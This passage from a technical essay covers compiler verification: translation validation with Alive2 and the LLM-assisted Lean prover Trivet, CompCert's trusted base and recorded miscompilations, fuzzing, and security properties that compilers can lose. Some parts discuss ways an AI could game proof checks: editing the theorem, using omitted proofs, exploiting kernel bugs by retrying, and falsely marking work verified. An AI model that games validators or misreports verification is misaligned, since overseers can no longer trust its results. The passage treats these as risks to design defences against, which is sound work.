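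Alive2's developers designed it to avoid false alarms, since compiler engineers would soon ignore a tool that kept raising them. As a result, it can accept a wrong translation with the message "Transformation seems to be correct!", for instance if the error appears only in loop iterations beyond those it unrolls. Alive2 therefore doesn't meet Leroy's definition of a verified validator. Nobody has proved its 23,000 lines of code correct, and it relies on Z3, in which the team found six bugs that could lead to wrong answers.

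### Trivet

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which uses the proof assistant Lean in place of a solver. A proof in Lean can cover all widths at once and, by induction, any number of loop iterations. Such proofs used to take experts a lot of work. In Trivet, a language model, GPT-5.5, writes the difficult parts.

Trivet first builds a scaffold, a Lean proof with gaps, using an ordinary program that follows fixed rules and doesn't involve the model. The program states the theorem that the target refines the source and splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour or poison can arise. It completes the cases in which the source's result is poison or undefined, since the target may then do almost anything. To fill the remaining gaps, someone must prove that whenever the source returns an ordinary value, the target returns the same value and has no undefined behaviour or poison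 of its own.

For (x × 2) ÷ 2 with the declaration, the scaffold would handle every x for which x × 2 overflows. The main gap would be a proof that, for numbers of any width w of at least two bits, if 2 × x is less than 2^w, then halving it gives x. The model fills such gaps, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until Lean accepts the proof or two hours have passed.

At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for a counterexample, such as "width 8, x = 200" for the version without the declaration. A fixed procedure turns the suggestion into a Lean proof that refinement fails. The model has five attempts. The first proof Lean accepts determines the verdict.

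Trivet accepts a proof of refinement only if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel accepts the completed proof | A proof with a faulty step |
| The proof contains neither `sorry` nor `admit` | A proof with a gap, since these commands make Lean take a statement on trust |
| The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms | A proof that assumes what it should prove, by way of a new axiom |
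| The source, the target and the theorem are unchanged | A proof of something easier |

The last condition matters because a small edit can make a false theorem true. If the model added the no-overflow declaration to the source, it could prove the 8-bit simplification correct. Trivet instructs the model not to make such changes, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model complying.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations drawn from LLVM's public records, half of them correct and half incorrect. It settled 147:

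| Transformations | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct, any width | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Incorrect, one width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Incorrect, any width | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
| Incorrect, with a loop | 14 | 13 | Not tested |

The comparison on correct transformations of one width partly reflects how the team chose the transformations. Half were cases that Alive2 could prove within ten seconds, and half were likely to take it longer. On the easy half, Alive2 took less than a second per case and Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. On the hard half, with a limit of two hours per case, Alive2 proved 5 of 15 and Trivet proved all 15, each within 21 minutes. It would make sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the cases that remain.

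One transformation replaces the test (x ÷ y) × y ≤ x with "true", which is correct because division rounds down. For 32-bit numbers, Alive2 had not produced an answer after two hours, because its solver breaks multiplication and division into operations on single bits and loses their algebraic structure. Trivet finished the same check in under six minutes.

The scaffold contributed a lot to these results. When the model had to write whole proofs alone, it proved 47 of the 60 correct transformations without loops, at an average cost of $13.23 each. With the scaffold, the same 47 cost $1.47 each. Checking whole programs would still be expensive. At this rate, 12,200 pairs like those from SQLite would cost about $18,000, and many would be harder than the test cases.

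Trivet handles only a narrow class of loops. The source must consist of an entry, one loop body that jumps back to itself, and an exit, and the target must have no loop. Necula's example does not qualify because its target still contains a loop. In a typical qualifying case, the source computes n ÷ a and then divides the result by b through repeated subtraction, while the target computes n ÷ (a × b) directly.

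With n = 50, a = 3 and b = 4, the source starts from 16 and subtracts 4 four times. The target divides 50 by 12 and also gets 4, since both round down. For the proof, the model has to find an equation that holds in every round. It found that the number of subtractions already made plus the number still to come equals n ÷ (a × b). In the example, this is 0 + 4 at the start, then 1 + 3, and finally 4 + 0.

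The one transformation that Trivet left unsettled also involves a loop. The source starts at 0 and adds x n times, and the target returns x × n. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but if x is poison and n is 0, the source never uses x and returns 0, while the target multiplies by x and returns poison. The model failed to find this case in five attempts, but the failure did no harm because Trivet didn't accept the transformation.

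Trivet covers only integer operations, not floating-point arithmetic or memory access. Its verdicts also depend on how well the Lean definitions describe LLVM's language.

### Validating the output of a learned translator

Nobody can prove a theorem about every output of a language model, but Leroy's argument doesn't require one. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, concludes that models are not perfectly reliable, so any system in which a model rewrites code directly needs a separate check of the result. It also describes a more cautious design, in which the model only chooses from transformations that the compiler already offers. This makes the model's choices safe but prevents it from discovering new transformations, whereas a proved validator would let it propose any transformation.

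It does not matter that a model gives different answers on different days, or that its makers replace it every few months, because the proof concerns only the validator. If the validator rejects a translation, the model can try again. (With a fallible validator, repeated attempts also give errors more chances to slip through.)

How often a validator accepts correct translations depends partly on how the translator works. Pnueli and colleagues could match the source to the generated code automatically because their code generator always produced a loop with the same five stages. Necula expected the heuristics for pairing branches to be the part of the validator most sensitive to compiler changes. A model follows no fixed plan that a validator could exploit. The best remedy is probably for the model to supply the match, like the map in Monniaux and Six's pass, or a complete proof, as in Trivet.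 If the map or proof is wrong, the validator just rejects the translation.

Even with such help, a validator that never accepts a wrong translation must reject some correct ones. Let P be any program that has no inputs or outputs and cannot go wrong. Suppose the source runs P and then sends a message, and the target is an endless empty loop. The target is correct exactly when P runs forever. A validator that always gave the right answer could therefore tell whether any such program ever ends, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. When the validator rejects a correct translation, an optimising compiler can keep the code it started with, and an agent can carry on without the compiled program, using the same resources as before.

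The second limitation is that both the source and its translation need a formal semantics. At the clinic, a validator could compare the five-line procedure with the faulty program that contains a copy of the registry, and would reject the program. If the agent had written the program directly from the English sentence, the validator could not generate any conditions to check.

### Proof-carrying code

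Proof-carrying code is a related method that needs no semantics for the source. The producer delivers a program with a proof that it has a stated property, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof. As Leroy points out, the recipient doesn't have to trust the producer or verify the compiler. The property is usually general, such as never misusing memory. Touchstone, a compiler Necula helped develop, attaches a proof that its output uses every value according to its type. These checks exposed many bugs in Touchstone early on, some in code taken from mature compilers.

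The clinic could demand a proof of `!send W valid` with every program the agent writes. This would require a formal semantics for the programming language, but not for English. The program with the copied registry would fail, since it sends data without getting a valid answer from the registry.

The program that blocks every request would still pass, although a validator that compared it with the five-line procedure would reject it. To rule it out, the clinic would also have to require a proof that the program sends the data whenever the registry returns "valid".

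## Assumptions behind the proofs and recorded miscompilations

CompCert's theorem relates two data structures inside a proof assistant, one for a C program and one for an assembly program. A user, however, starts with a text file and ends up with a program running on a chip. The theorem's conclusion applies to that running program only if the software and hardware outside the proof behave as the proof assumes, and if the tools that checked the proof work. That software, hardware and those tools are the proof's trusted base.

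*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports a division of trusted bases into formal models, such as a description of a processor, components without a model, such as an operating system, and the tools that check proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through CompCert's trusted base part by part and collected the bugs on record. None of them lay in the proved parts. A program takes this path:

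```
C file
   -> preprocessor, parser            partly proved
C program as a data structure
   -> translation and optimisation    proved
assembly program as a data structure
   -> expansion, printing             unproved
assembly text
   -> assembler, linker               outside software
executable file
   -> processor
```

### Reading the source

CompCert's parser is proved to follow a formal grammar of C, but the code that splits the text into symbols before parsing is unproved, as is the code that simplifies the result and works out the types afterwards. The program's meaning comes from a formal semantics that CompCert's developers wrote to match the C standard, and nobody can prove that the two agree because the standard is written in English.

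An error at this stage gives the proved passes the wrong program to preserve. CompCert once mishandled programs like this one:

```
char a[] = {1, 2, 3};
int main() {
    char a[] = {5, 6, 7, 8}, b[sizeof(a)];
    return sizeof(b);
}
```

The program declares two arrays called `a`. Under the C standard, `sizeof(a)`, the size of `a` in bytes, refers to the four-byte array declared just before it, so the program should return 4. CompCert used the three-byte array from the first line, so the program returned 3.

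Two proofs can also rest on different assumptions about C. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a correctness proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, argues against relying on CompCert to complete that proof, because nobody can be certain that CompCert and the Isabelle proof are based on the same assumptions about C. He considers it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and validate the translation.

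CompCert handles some C features, such as passing a whole record to a function instead of its address, only through optional, unproved code that rewrites them before the proved passes. Cautious users avoid these options. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software whose developers compile with CompCert and strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

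### Writing the target

Most of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé list are in the code that prints CompCert's final data structure as text for an assembler. This printer has a separate case for each instruction. If a case contains a typo, the assembler usually rejects the output, but it accepts the output if the typo produces a valid but wrong instruction.

CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their operands in the wrong order. Swapping b and c, for instance, turns 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 into 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. In CompCert-KVX, a version for Kalray processors, the printer wrote "and" instead of "nand", which inverts every bit of the result. Compilers rarely select either instruction, so ordinary use didn't expose the bugs.

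Some entries in the data structure stand for several instructions. One stands for copying a block of memory, and code that has not been proved correct expands it into a series of loads and stores. On four kinds of processor, that code incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, so CompCert produced wrong programs that assembled and linked without errors.

A false assumption in a formal model can stay harmless until someone relies on it. The expansions use some registers as scratch space, and CompCert's formal description of assembly language has to list the registers that each expansion overwrites. Several lists were incomplete, but apparently no miscompilation resulted, because CompCert kept nothing important in the omitted registers.

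But suppose a developer had added a common optimisation for functions that call no other function. Such a function needn't save its return address, the place where the processor should continue when the function ends, because nothing in the function should overwrite it. On two processor families, some expansions did overwrite it. The developer could have proved the optimisation correct in Rocq, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

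CompCert-KVX had a comparable fault in its model of the processor. The KVX can load data speculatively, before the program has established that the address is valid, and it returns 0 for an invalid address. The model returned 0 for every address that is invalid in C, such as the cell just past the end of an array. But the processor checks only whether the address is in a page of memory that the program may use. The cell past the array usually is in such a page, so the load returns whatever is stored there. An optimisation that relied on the 0 would have been proved correct but produced wrong results. The developers changed the 0 in the model to "undefined", which permits any value.

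The external assembler and linker can introduce errors, but they can also catch the compiler's. CompCert once produced a memory offset too large for a PowerPC instruction's 16-bit field, and the assembler rejected the program. For some processors, AbsInt sells Valex, a tool that compares the executable with CompCert's assembly code.

Linking also joins code from different compilers, and those compilers have to follow the same conventions. For example, when a 32-bit number sits in a 64-bit register, some conventions require the upper half to be zero and others allow any value. If CompCert's code relies on the upper half being zero and the calling code leaves a 1 in its lowest bit, 5 becomes 4,294,967,301. CompCert's manual lists the differences between its conventions and those of other compilers, but people wrote the list by hand, without a formal analysis.

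The last assumption on this path is that the processor works as its manual describes. In 1994 Intel admitted that its Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly, and the company took a $475 million write-off. Monniaux and Boulmé point out an oddity in how CompCert treats division. The result is assumed to be correct if a processor instruction or library routine does the division, and has to be proved correct only if CompCert builds the division out of simpler instructions. Libraries have bugs too; several releases of Berkeley SoftFloat, a well-known floating-point library, computed some square roots incorrectly.

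### Building the compiler

CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq's language. Rocq's extractor removes the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler turns that into the program people run. If the extractor changed the meaning of the code, that program would differ from the one that was proved correct. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert miscompile. They add that CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so the extractor has been tested less than its importance would suggest. The OCaml compiler is also part of the trusted base, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert code that appears in no source file.

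CompCert also calls helper programs written directly in OCaml, such as the one that assigns variables to registers. Even when proved code checks their results, the proofs still assume that these helpers always give the same answer for the same input, as Rocq functions do, but OCaml functions can give different answers. For example, if an OCaml function `f` returns the number of times it has run, Rocq can prove that `f() = f()`, but when the program runs, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2, so the comparison is false.

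CompCert's register allocator does keep some variables between calls. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that this could lead to wrong code, but they don't regard it as obviously impossible. For a learned translator the assumption is plainly false. Consider a shorter version of Leroy's `checked_compile`:

```
if validate(S, compile(S)): return compile(S)
else: return error
```

This is mathematically equivalent to the original. But if `compile` is a language model, the second call may return a program that nobody has validated. The original avoids this by storing the target in T, checking T and returning that same T.

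Axioms are statements that Rocq accepts without proof. If they contradict one another, anything can be proved, including the correctness of a broken compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a developer who means to declare a whole number n with 0 ≤ n < 10, but types 0 instead of 10. No number satisfies 0 ≤ n < 0, so the declaration is a contradiction. Even a consistent axiom can be false of the running program, for instance if the developer declares a number below 10 and then connects it to an OCaml constant with the value 11. CompCert has no axioms of this kind. It adds three general principles of logic, which logicians have shown to be consistent with Rocq's own.

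When a proof is omitted, the checker accepts the unproved claim as if it were an axiom. Symbolic Software (2026) described such a case in Libcrux, a cryptographic library with formal proofs, during a dispute with the library's developers. According to the report, the formal specification for part of ML-KEM, an encryption method, had been wrong since August 2024 and didn't match the code. The checker never reported the mismatch because it was set to accept that module's proofs without checking them. The project's status file still marked the module as verified.

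### Bugs in proof checkers

Finally, the proof assistant must not accept invalid proofs. In Rocq this depends mainly on the kernel, which has had about one critical bug a year on average. Rocq's developers added a faster evaluator to the kernel, and an early version of it allowed a proof of "false" from any data type with more than 255 cases. Users can also switch off some of Rocq's checks, including the one that requires every function to finish. Without that check, a function that calls itself forever could "prove" anything. CompCert's developers leave it on.

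Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried about bugs in Coq's kernel. For such a bug to cause a miscompilation, CompCert's developers would have to trigger it by accident, in an innocent-looking proof about an optimisation that is wrong so rarely that tests miss it. This argument is convincing as long as the people who write the proofs want them to be right.

In July 2026, people looking for kernel bugs in Lean found two within a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, although such a program already had cruder ways to do this.

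Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on for nearly a century. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian, 2026), Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. It exploited a gap in how the kernel checked certain nested data types. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a short proof of "false".

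Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Independent checkers are unlikely to fail together by accident, but someone who knows a bug in each can write a false proof that both will accept.

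Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the bug was in a function that extracts substrings. Trail of Bits had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These cases weaken the argument from accident for systems like Trivet. A model that keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof may find a flaw that no honest mathematician would encounter. It would help to restrict the commands the model may use and to keep both Lean and an independent checker up to date.

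### Testing compilers with random programs

Bugs in compilers without a proof give a baseline for judging those in CompCert's trusted base. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The team compiled every program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If a program prints 5182 when compiled with two of the compilers and 5190 with a third, the third compiler is probably wrong. The team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

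The method works only if each test program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 situations in which compilers may choose between several results. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it, discards fragments that could lead to either, and adds checks to the rest, for example around additions that might overflow.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. All 11 crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC and LLVM accounted for 281 of the bugs, including crashes:

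| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | 0 | 10 |
| Optimisations that do not depend on the processor | 49 | 75 |
| Producing code for a processor | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |

CompCert had bugs too. In one test program, a function returned the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. Since `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which makes −1 the largest 32-bit number. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved code that reads the source. Two more bugs led to the oversized PowerPC offsets that the assembler rejected.

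Csmith found many of the GCC and LLVM bugs in their optimisation passes, but it found none in CompCert's. After the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no miscompilations. CompCert has fewer optimisations than GCC, which may explain part of the difference but hardly explains why Csmith found no bugs in its optimisation passes.

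GCC's own large test suite ran 75.1% of the compiler's lines. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs, the share rose only to 75.6%. Random programs evidently find bugs mostly in code the existing tests already run, by combining features in ways nobody had tried. Tests that run every line of an agent's compiled workflow could miss errors for the same reason.

### Deleting code that never runs

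*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes a way to test a compiler without comparing it with another. The paper's tool, Orion, runs a program on some input, records which statements never run, and deletes some of them. The shortened program must behave exactly like the original on that input, so if the compiled versions behave differently on it, the compiler has a bug.

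A compiler runs before the program's input is known, so it has to analyse all of the code. Deleting statements that don't run on a given input can therefore change which optimisations it applies. Orion found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM in eleven months, most of them miscompilations. Le and colleagues also tested CompCert, though less heavily, and found a few problems in the code that reads the source but none in the proved parts.

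One of the GCC bugs came from a random program of almost 3,000 lines. In simplified form, the faulty part looks like this:

```
c = 0
for b from 4 down to -29:
    while c is not 0:
        e = (a > 2147483647 - b)
```

Since c is 0, the inner loop never runs, and the program should end at once. GCC compiled it into one that runs forever.

The value of 2147483647 − b stays the same throughout the inner loop, so GCC moved the subtraction out in front of it:

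```
c = 0
for b from 4 down to -29:
    temp = 2147483647 - b
    while c is not 0:
        e = (a > temp)
```

The subtraction now runs in every round of the outer loop. In the sixth round, b is −1 and the result is 2147483648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. This overflow is undefined behaviour in C. GCC detected it, treated the program as faulty, and generated an endless loop.

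In the original program, other statements in the inner loop would have changed b, so GCC left the subtraction where it was. Orion deleted those statements because they never ran.

A proof would have exposed the conflict, because no single semantics for GCC's intermediate language justifies both steps. If overflow is undefined in that language, moving the subtraction is wrong, because it adds undefined behaviour to a program that had none. If overflow wraps around, the move is correct, but GCC has no reason to treat the program as faulty.

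An LLVM bug that Orion found has the same pattern. One optimisation combined the handling of three neighbouring bytes into a four-byte load. Another then treated reading the fourth byte as an access beyond the end of the data, which is undefined, and left out instructions that the program needed. Alive2 later found 47 more bugs in LLVM, even after years of such testing.

### Verified systems on a real network

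Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the same pattern outside compilers. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
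| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in Chapar tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, which keep the copies consistent when servers fail, are notoriously hard to program. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs within a year.

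Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about what the operating system does. Verdi's code, for example, treated the data returned by one network receive call as a complete request. When only part of a request had arrived, the server tried to interpret the fragment and crashed.

The second specification bug was an omission. A network may deliver a request twice, and IronFleet discards the duplicate so that a request to add 1 does not add 2. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require duplicates to be discarded. IronFleet's developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not cover duplicates. Users of such a system might well assume that it did.

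The build tool mishandled crashes of the prover, the program that searches for proofs. It read a first message, which listed no errors, and stopped before a second, which showed that the prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing every verifier on programs it should reject. They also suggest breaking an implementation on purpose to see whether verification still succeeds. Both tests take little effort and would suit a clinic that has an agent's programs checked automatically.

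In April 2026 kirancodes.me reported two similar faults that affected lean-zip, a program for compressed archives with a correctness proof in Lean. A specially made 156-byte archive listed the size of a compressed file as the largest possible 64-bit number. Lean-zip's archive parser passed this number on without checking it. Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, added room for a header, and the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes of memory and tried to read the full amount into them.

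### A miscompiled language model

Language models are compiled programs too. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, where a compiler called XLA translates the models' operations. In September 2025, the company published a postmortem of three overlapping faults that had made answers worse. One was a miscompilation, which according to InfoQ (2025) came from a latent bug in XLA and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

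The bug was in approximate top-k, an operation that helps to choose the next token. A model gives every possible token a score. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, and the system then picks one of them at random, favouring higher scores. If "valid" has a score of 0.6, "expired" 0.3 and "none" 0.1, and k is 2, the system should choose between "valid" and "expired". The approximate version is faster but can occasionally miss one of the highest scores. If the compiled operation returns the wrong tokens, the system can pick one that the model scored low, even though the model is working correctly.

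Such a fault is hard to find by testing. Csmith's method depends on every program having one correct output, but an approximate operation may differ from the exact answer even when compiled correctly, and the random choice that follows makes the output vary between runs. A tester would have to compare token frequencies over many runs. Anthropic's engineers also had to separate this fault from the other two. One of those, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to another model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

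If a model with this fault wrote the clinic's program, a validator could still catch the resulting errors, but it could not check decisions the model makes while the program runs, such as whether a file contains patient data.

### The same assumptions in an AI that compiles its own knowledge

The counterparts in the last column are hypothetical, apart from the one about `!send W valid`.

| Assumption | Recorded failure | Counterpart in an AI |
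|---|---|---|
| The translator reads the source as its author meant it | CompCert measured the wrong array | The model takes "agreement in force" to mean "agreement on file" |
| The formal model of the target matches the machine | On the KVX, a load that should return 0 could return other data | The agent's description of the registry leaves out that it can return old entries |
| Unproved final steps keep the meaning | CompCert-KVX printed "and" for "nand" | A template that turns a checked plan into code swaps the firm and the patient |
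| Surrounding software behaves as expected | Verdi treated part of a request as a whole one | A workflow treats the first page of search results as the full list |
| A helper gives the same answer every time | None known in CompCert | The agent validates one output of a model and runs another |
| Every proof is complete | Libcrux took a module's proof for granted, according to Symbolic Software | The agent labels a skill "verified" although its tests never ran |
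| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Lean and Nanoda accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture | A model that tries again after every rejection finds a bug in the validator |
| The specification covers everything that matters | IronFleet passed verification without its protection against duplicates | `!send W valid` accepts a program that never sends anything |
| The software that runs the translator is correct | XLA miscompiled the choice of tokens | The model writes a wrong program from correct instructions |

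## Goals that a correct compiler can still lose

If every assumption behind CompCert's proof holds, including those about the processor, the compiled program does only what its source allows. This is enough to preserve a goal such as "send no data before a valid answer from the registry", but not "reveal nothing about other patients", because a program can follow its source in every run and still reveal secrets through choices that the source leaves open.

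### Goals about one run and goals about many

A program satisfies `!send W valid` if every one of its runs does, so each run can be checked separately. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of goal a trace property in *Hyperproperties* (2009), where a trace is the record of one run. A hyperproperty is a goal about the whole set of a program's runs.

Let T be the set of the source's runs and T′ the set of the target's. If the source never goes wrong, refinement means that every run of the target is also a run of the source (T′ ⊆ T).

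| | Trace property | Hyperproperty |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A set P of acceptable runs | A set H of acceptable sets of runs |
| The source satisfies it if | T ⊆ P | T ∈ H |
| Consequence for the target | T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, so the target satisfies it too | T′ may be a different set from T, and H may not contain it |

In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, and its source leaves the choice open. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is. A compiler may turn this into a program that always outputs h. The source allowed every run of the new program, but now anyone who sees the output knows the secret.

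Refinement only removes runs, so it preserves exactly those hyperproperties that removing runs cannot break. One of them is observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same public starting data to look the same to the public. Removing runs cannot create a pair that differs. The program with the secret bit never had this property, since one run could output 0 and another 1. It satisfied only a looser goal, generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. A compiler can break this goal by removing the third run and keeping the other two.

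The exact wording of a goal therefore matters:

| Goal for the clinic | Does refinement preserve it? |
|---|---|
| No data goes out before a valid answer | Yes |
| Every run ends with data sent or a report | Yes |
| Patients who differ only in postcode always get the same offer | Yes |
| Patients who differ only in postcode have the same possible offers | Not necessarily |
| The possible replies to one user do not depend on another user's data | Not necessarily |
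| The average response time over all runs is under one second | Not necessarily |

A correct compiler can still lose the goal of treating patients the same regardless of postcode. Suppose the source says "offer a morning or an afternoon appointment", so patients from two postcodes have the same possible offers. The compiled program could give mornings to one postcode and afternoons to the other without ever making an offer that the source forbids.

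In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) adds robustness to the requirements that can't be judged from single runs. Robustness could mean, for example, that a small change in a patient's data changes the result only slightly.

### Secrets in the order of a list

Chlipala illustrates the danger with a mail server. When an employee asks for a list of messages, the specification requires the server to return all of them, in any order. Five messages have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so the order of one list can carry up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information.

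For example, the possible orders can be numbered alphabetically from 0 (ABCDE) to 119 (EDCBA). The boss's inbox contains a message saying that the firm will dismiss 37 people. If the server returns the list as BDAEC, which is order 37, an employee who knows the numbering can learn how many people will be dismissed. Nineteen such lists would be enough to reveal a 128-bit encryption key. Every list contains the right five messages, so the server would pass a test that checks its output against the specification.

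A well-meaning programmer could introduce a leak like this by listing messages in the order the disk stores them, which is faster. Other users' mail can affect that order. The obvious fix is to specify the order, such as newest first with a fixed rule for ties, but then the server has to sort the list and can't use the faster method.

### An average that falls from 5 to 0

Suppose the source lets the clinic's program offer either of two open appointments, one worth 10 points to the patient and the other worth 0. Running the source in an interpreter that picks at random gives an average of about 5 points. The compiler then produces a program that always offers the appointment worth 0. This translation is correct because the source allows either choice, but the average drops to 0.

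The source does not guarantee an average of 5, because its semantics lists the possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. If the language had a formal notion of probability and the source specified picking each appointment half of the time, a compiled program that always picked the worse one would be a miscompilation.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a stronger form of refinement for data structures shared by several threads. This refinement preserves all hyperproperties, including probabilistic ones. It relies on schedulers, which are rules for settling the open choices, and a program satisfies a hyperproperty only if it does so under each deterministic scheduler separately. One such scheduler always picks the appointment worth 0, so the source program fails the goal "average at least 5" by this standard, and the clinic would find this out before compiling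 it.

### Time and other side channels

A side channel reveals information about a computation through something other than its output, such as its running time. Suppose a program compares a four-digit PIN with a guess and stops at the first wrong digit. A guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to reject. Someone who can measure the difference can find the digits one by one, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

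Cryptographers protect their code with a discipline called constant time. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* that the name is misleading. The running time may vary, but the program's branches and the memory addresses it uses must not depend on secrets. To state this formally, researchers extend the semantics with a log of every branch and address, and require any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same log.

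A compiler can break this rule without changing any result. Let s be a secret bit, and let the program select a if s is 1 and b if s is 0:

```
r = s * a + (1 - s) * b
```

The line contains no branch. To save the multiplications, a compiler might produce this:

```
if s == 1: r = a
else: r = b
```

The value of r is the same, but the log now contains s. Unlike the mail server's source, this program's source left no choices open. The program lost the property because the log isn't observable behaviour under the compiler's theorem.

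### Intentions that the source cannot state

Programmers also hold beliefs about their programs that the language gives them no way to express. Bowman (2025), in *The Ethical Compiler*, discusses code that overwrites a password in memory after use:

```
key = read_key()
work_with(key)
key = 0
```

Since nothing reads `key` after the last line, an optimising compiler may delete that line. The key then stays in memory, where an attacker may find it later. CompCert's theorem permits the deletion because it treats the contents of registers and memory as internal, as Monniaux explains in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023). A C programmer can declare a global variable `volatile`, which makes each write to it observable in CompCert.

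Bowman reports a more direct proposal by D'Silva, Payer and Song to add two keywords to C. The keyword `secure` would mark writes that the compiler must keep, and `lockstep` would mark code whose timing matters. The semantics would also have to change, because a language can't define a guarantee about timing if its semantics doesn't include time.

Deng and Namjoshi showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether deleting an unused write creates a leak, so a compiler can't always work out for itself which writes matter. Bowman objects that even a perfect analysis would establish only that a leak exists, not whether the programmer minds it.

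Arithmetic offers another example. Bowman, in *Do compilers respect programmers?*, warns that some compilers regroup calculations with floating-point numbers, depending on their settings. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so the grouping can change the answer:

```
(1e20 - 1e20) + 1    = 1
1e20 + (-1e20 + 1)   = 0
```

In the second line, −1e20 + 1 rounds back to −1e20, losing the 1. A programmer who chose the first grouping to avoid this cannot express that choice in a language that treats the two groupings as interchangeable.

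Sometimes programmers don't specify a goal even though the language lets them express it. Software for the Mars Climate Orbiter calculated an impulse in pound-force seconds, while the spacecraft's controllers assumed newton seconds. A correct compiler preserves such a mistake. If the program had declared the two units as different types, the compiler would have rejected it.

### Protection against hostile code

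Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, notes that compilers can provide security either by adding protections or by preserving those already in the source code. Research on preserving protections has produced many definitions of secure compilation because programs face different attackers.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who controls code linked into the program. Suppose the clinic's program writes its log using a malicious outside library. The source language may prevent the library from accessing the program's private variables, but machine code has no such rule. A secure compiler must ensure that any guarantee the program keeps with every possible library in the source language also holds with every possible library in machine code.

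A compiler can preserve goals that are trace properties by keeping the library from interfering with the program's data. To preserve goals that are hyperproperties, it must also keep the library from reading that data.

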